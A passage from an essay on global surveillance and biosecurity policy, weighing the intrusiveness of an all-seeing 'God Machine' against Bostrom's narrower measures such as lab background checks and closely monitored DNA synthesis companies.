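A short list does not reduce the surveillance either. The God Machine has to read every mind to find the few people planning murder, and the tags would record everyone's conversations. People may resent this even if they agree with every item on the list. Most Iranians surveyed in 2025 thought that women should wear hijab, yet most also opposed confronting those who did not. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people may not accept a camera around their necks to prevent it.

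Bostrom also suggests more limited measures that avoid watching everybody, and he recommends starting with these. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and track dangerous materials. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order for researchers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This arrangement would control a narrow point of supply, where the historical record is more encouraging, though bootleggers set up sham businesses to obtain industrial alcohol and a terrorist might set up a sham laboratory. It would protect only against foreseen dangers. But when a company refused an order, the researcher would know and could appeal.
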